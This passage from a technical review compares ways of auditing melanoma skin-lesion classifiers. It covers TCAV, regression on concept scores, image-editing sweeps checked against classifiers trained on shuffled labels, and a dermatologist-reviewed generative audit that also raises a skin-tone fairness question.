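Rahman and colleagues ran their own version of TCAV on the 16 matched controls and the version in the Captum library on three of them. They also tried a regression that predicts a classifier's logit from the concept scores and average colour of real images. The table shows how many targets each method recovered and how similarly it ranked the concepts for pairs of classifiers. The similarity measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

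| Method | Matched controls recovered | Similarity, same architecture and new seed | Similarity, different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-editing audit | 16 of 16 | 0.883 | 0.717 |
| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.318 | 0.072 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.976 | 0.647 |

TCAV recovered 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls but failed on all four vision transformers, for a total of 11 of 16. An auditor of a convolutional network could reasonably take this as support for TCAV, at least when a classifier has learned one concept and little else. The result for vision transformers is discouraging, although it comes from only four controls.

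Captum failed more because of its default settings and the chosen layer than because of the idea behind TCAV. The researchers ran it only at a late layer, where nearly all its scores were exactly 0 or 1 (see the first section), and it can't rank concepts that all score 1. Captum 0.9.0 also misreported the accuracy of the linear classifiers, giving about 0.5 even for two sets of examples that were perfectly separable. This error does not affect the TCAV scores, but an auditor who followed the advice to check the accuracy of each concept vector would have discarded good vectors.

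The low similarity between seeds is a more serious problem for TCAV. A similar problem appeared in the heart recordings, where scores for the same concept changed direction after retraining. Much of this instability probably comes from TCAV itself, because the image-editing audit gave similar results for melanoma classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Some of it may reflect real differences in how those classifiers use the concepts.

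However, high similarity does not prove that a method is right. The image-editing audit runs every classifier on the same generated images, and a knob that changes an image a lot will tend to change any classifier's output. This may explain part of the 0.717 similarity between different classifiers. The regression was the most stable method and also recovered every control. Its main weakness is that it goes wrong when concepts occur together, and the matched controls can't test for this because matching removes most of that overlap. The melanoma classifiers learned from images in which the concepts do occur together, and for them the regression and the audit disagreed.

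### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

A method that finds every target might also find targets that don't exist. As a negative control, the researchers trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. To pass, the audit's largest effect for this classifier had to be less than 0.25 times the typical largest effect for the melanoma classifiers. The audit passed easily, with a ratio of 0.023 (0.091 versus 3.99 logits). TCAV's ratio was 0.834, which suggests that it could barely distinguish a classifier trained on real melanoma labels from one trained on shuffled ones.

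The comparison was unfair because the two methods use different units. The classifier trained on shuffled labels had learned almost nothing, so its logits hardly varied. Their standard deviation on real images was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so any effect measured in logits was bound to be small. TCAV counts only signs, so its scores do not shrink when a network's outputs do. When the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits, the audit's ratio rose from 0.023 to 0.47, which is still lower than TCAV's but above the limit of 0.25.

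One such classifier was therefore not enough to judge either method, and the researchers trained 17 more. They call all 18 null classifiers and use their responses as a null distribution for the audit. (They did not run TCAV on the additional 17.) The null classifiers revealed two weaknesses:

- **Significance tests.** The test for a single classifier gave a positive and significant result in 13% of the combinations of null classifier, knob and starting values. A valid test would do this at most about 2.5% of the time if the knobs had no effect.
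- **Rankings.** Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 null classifiers. Under the rule for matched controls, four of them would have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

These findings differ from false positives such as a significant TCAV score for an unused concept, because the images and the null classifier's output really did change. Almost any function of an image's pixels will respond somewhat when a lesion becomes darker, and enough sweeps will make even a tiny response significant. The auditor wants to know whether the classifier responds more than one that has learned nothing about melanoma, and a test against zero cannot show this.

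The researchers found that a standardised margin worked better:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the logits

For example, if the effects are 4 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the margin is 1.5. All 8 controls for pigment network, all 8 for vascular structures and 7 of the 8 for pigmentation had larger margins than every null classifier. The margins for the regression controls were close to 0, so their perfect results under the original rule were weaker evidence than they seemed. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the data, and it still needs to be tested on new controls.

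### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

The pigmentation result is the firmest when compared against the null distribution. The pigmentation sweep raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 (three architectures with five seeds each), by 3.12 on average. It did the same in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, another collection of skin images, by 4.01 on average.

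For the six ISIC 2020 melanoma classifiers in the main comparison, the average effect was 1.01 standard deviations of the logits, about four times the average of 0.23 for the null classifiers, which were trained on shuffled labels. But the 95th percentile of the null classifiers was 0.88, so at least one of them responded almost as strongly as a typical melanoma classifier. One of the six melanoma classifiers fell below 0.88, so a single classifier might not be distinguishable from the null classifiers, even though the group as a whole is.

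Eighteen null classifiers are also too few for a conventional test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value under the corrected formula for permutation tests is 1/19, or about 0.053. Testing one concept at that level requires at least 19 null classifiers, and correcting for several concepts requires more.

The regression sweep raised the logit by 2.17 on average in the six main ISIC 2020 classifiers, but by only 0.53 in the six HAM10000 classifiers. The effect was clearly positive in just one of the HAM10000 classifiers. The regression controls also had margins near zero, so these results don't support the claim that melanoma classifiers in general rely on regression structures.

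The vascular sweep shows how an audit can miss a concept. Its average effect was only 0.29 in the six main classifiers, although the regression on real images ranked vascular structures first in all of them. To explain this discrepancy, the researchers predicted each change in the logit from the measured changes in the seven concepts and in colour. According to this analysis, the added vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but the vascular knob also reduced other concepts, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77 and offset part of this increase.

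In the same analysis of the pigmentation sweep, the change in pigmentation accounted for 0.38 to 1.38 logits, the change in colour for about as much, and the change in veil for at most 0.50. In the 31 sweeps where pigmentation increased more than any other concept, the logit still rose in all six classifiers. These findings make it unlikely that the classifiers were responding mainly to veil. They don't show whether the classifiers were responding to irregular pigmentation or to a general darkening, and the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit. The researchers also devised the analysis after seeing the first results.

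Two features of the images limit how far the findings apply. First, the generated images were only 128 × 128 pixels, and the researchers reduced the real images to the same size before training the classifiers. This may have made fine structures such as the pigment network hard to see, which could explain why the pigment-network sweep had almost no effect on average (0.05). A classifier that works with full-sized photographs might use the pigment network more. Second, the classifiers separated real melanomas from benign lesions with areas under the ROC curve of 0.870 to 0.913, but reached only 0.629 to 0.677 on generated images. The generated images lack something that helps the classifiers recognise real melanomas, and the audit can't measure how much they rely on it.

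No dermatologist rated the edits either, so the "pigmentation" the knob adds may not be the kind that doctors associate with melanoma. Other projects have included related checks. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of edited retinal images, ophthalmologists and AI researchers rated how realistic the images looked. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that three independent tissue classifiers shifted their predictions in the intended direction. Using classifiers costs less than getting expert ratings, but classifiers trained on similar data may have learned the same shortcut, so their agreement can't replace an expert's judgement.

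### Dermatologists compare the edited images

In an earlier audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps and an academic model whose later version has approval for use in Europe. They trained a generative model to make two realistic versions of each photograph, both close to the original, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Dermatologists then described the differences, so the audit did not start from a list of concepts.

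DeGrave (2024) explains in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, why he did not use TCAV. He raises several doubts about its validity, particularly its assumption that a vector represents each concept well. Nicolson and colleagues later found weak vectors for dermoscopic signs in their melanoma classifier, which supports this concern.

A generator of this kind can also mislead, because it may change features that the classifier does not use. DeGrave describes a test with a known answer. The researchers trained a classifier on skin images, then trained the generator on copies in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. The classifier's training images did not have the dot, so its predictions were unlikely to depend on it. The original version of the method still changed the dot. Part of the system checks whether generated images look real, and it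 compared each one with real images of the same predicted class, so a malignant image without a dot looked fake. When the researchers made it compare each image with real images of *any* class, the generator stopped changing the dot. This is a useful negative control, though it covers only one classifier and one very simple artefact.

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, independently compared pairs based on 100 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument) and 92 ordinary photographs. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image it had scored as malignant. At first they described the differences in their own words, and the researchers later turned these descriptions into a list. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the 960 pairs for five classifiers would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. The audit also needed ten generators,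 and training each one took between a week and a month on a single graphics card.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image. It usually made the prediction more malignant, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs. In dermoscopic images, darker pigmentation made its predictions more benign.

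The dermatologists also noticed differences in the skin around the lesion, such as brown spots, hair, texture and a pink tint. Brown spots can indicate sun damage, which is relevant to melanoma risk, but a pink tint more likely reflects the lighting or the camera. To test the tint's effect directly, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 images and measured the classifiers' outputs. Pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, consistent with the image pairs the dermatologists had compared. The largest average change in output was 0.17, enough to alter the diagnosis for lesions near the threshold.

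This approach suits an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Rahman and colleagues could not have discovered a reliance on hair or pink skin, because neither was among their seven concepts. But this approach gives less precise evidence about each difference. The two images in a pair usually differ in several ways, and the number of pairs in which a difference appears does not measure how strongly the classifier depends on it. The dermatologists typically agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. DeGrave also notes that the generator may rarely make some kinds of change, such as altering the size of a lesion. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar framework from Google that combines generated images with expert review.

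Both melanoma audits found that classifiers respond to pigmentation, even though they used different classifiers, generators and ways of interpreting the images. This agreement supports the finding but does not settle it, because darkening a lesion may be one of the easiest changes for a generator to make. The null classifiers of Rahman and colleagues also responded most to pigmentation. Applying the method of DeGrave and colleagues to classifiers trained on shuffled labels would show how often darker pigmentation appears when the labels are unrelated to the images.

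The audit also raised a question about fairness, because in some of the pairs the malignant version had darker skin around the lesion. This was most noticeable for SIIM-ISIC, a classifier modelled on the winner of a public competition. An earlier study had found that skin-lesion classifiers perform worse on darker skin, and a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of melanoma would raise more false alarms in patients with dark skin. But the darkening in the generated images could equally represent dimmer lighting. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by changing the brightness of real photographs, but DeGrave reports that the results varied considerably with how they changed it. To settle the question, an auditor would have to compare false alarms and missed melanomas between patients with lighter and darker skin, using photographs taken under the same conditions.
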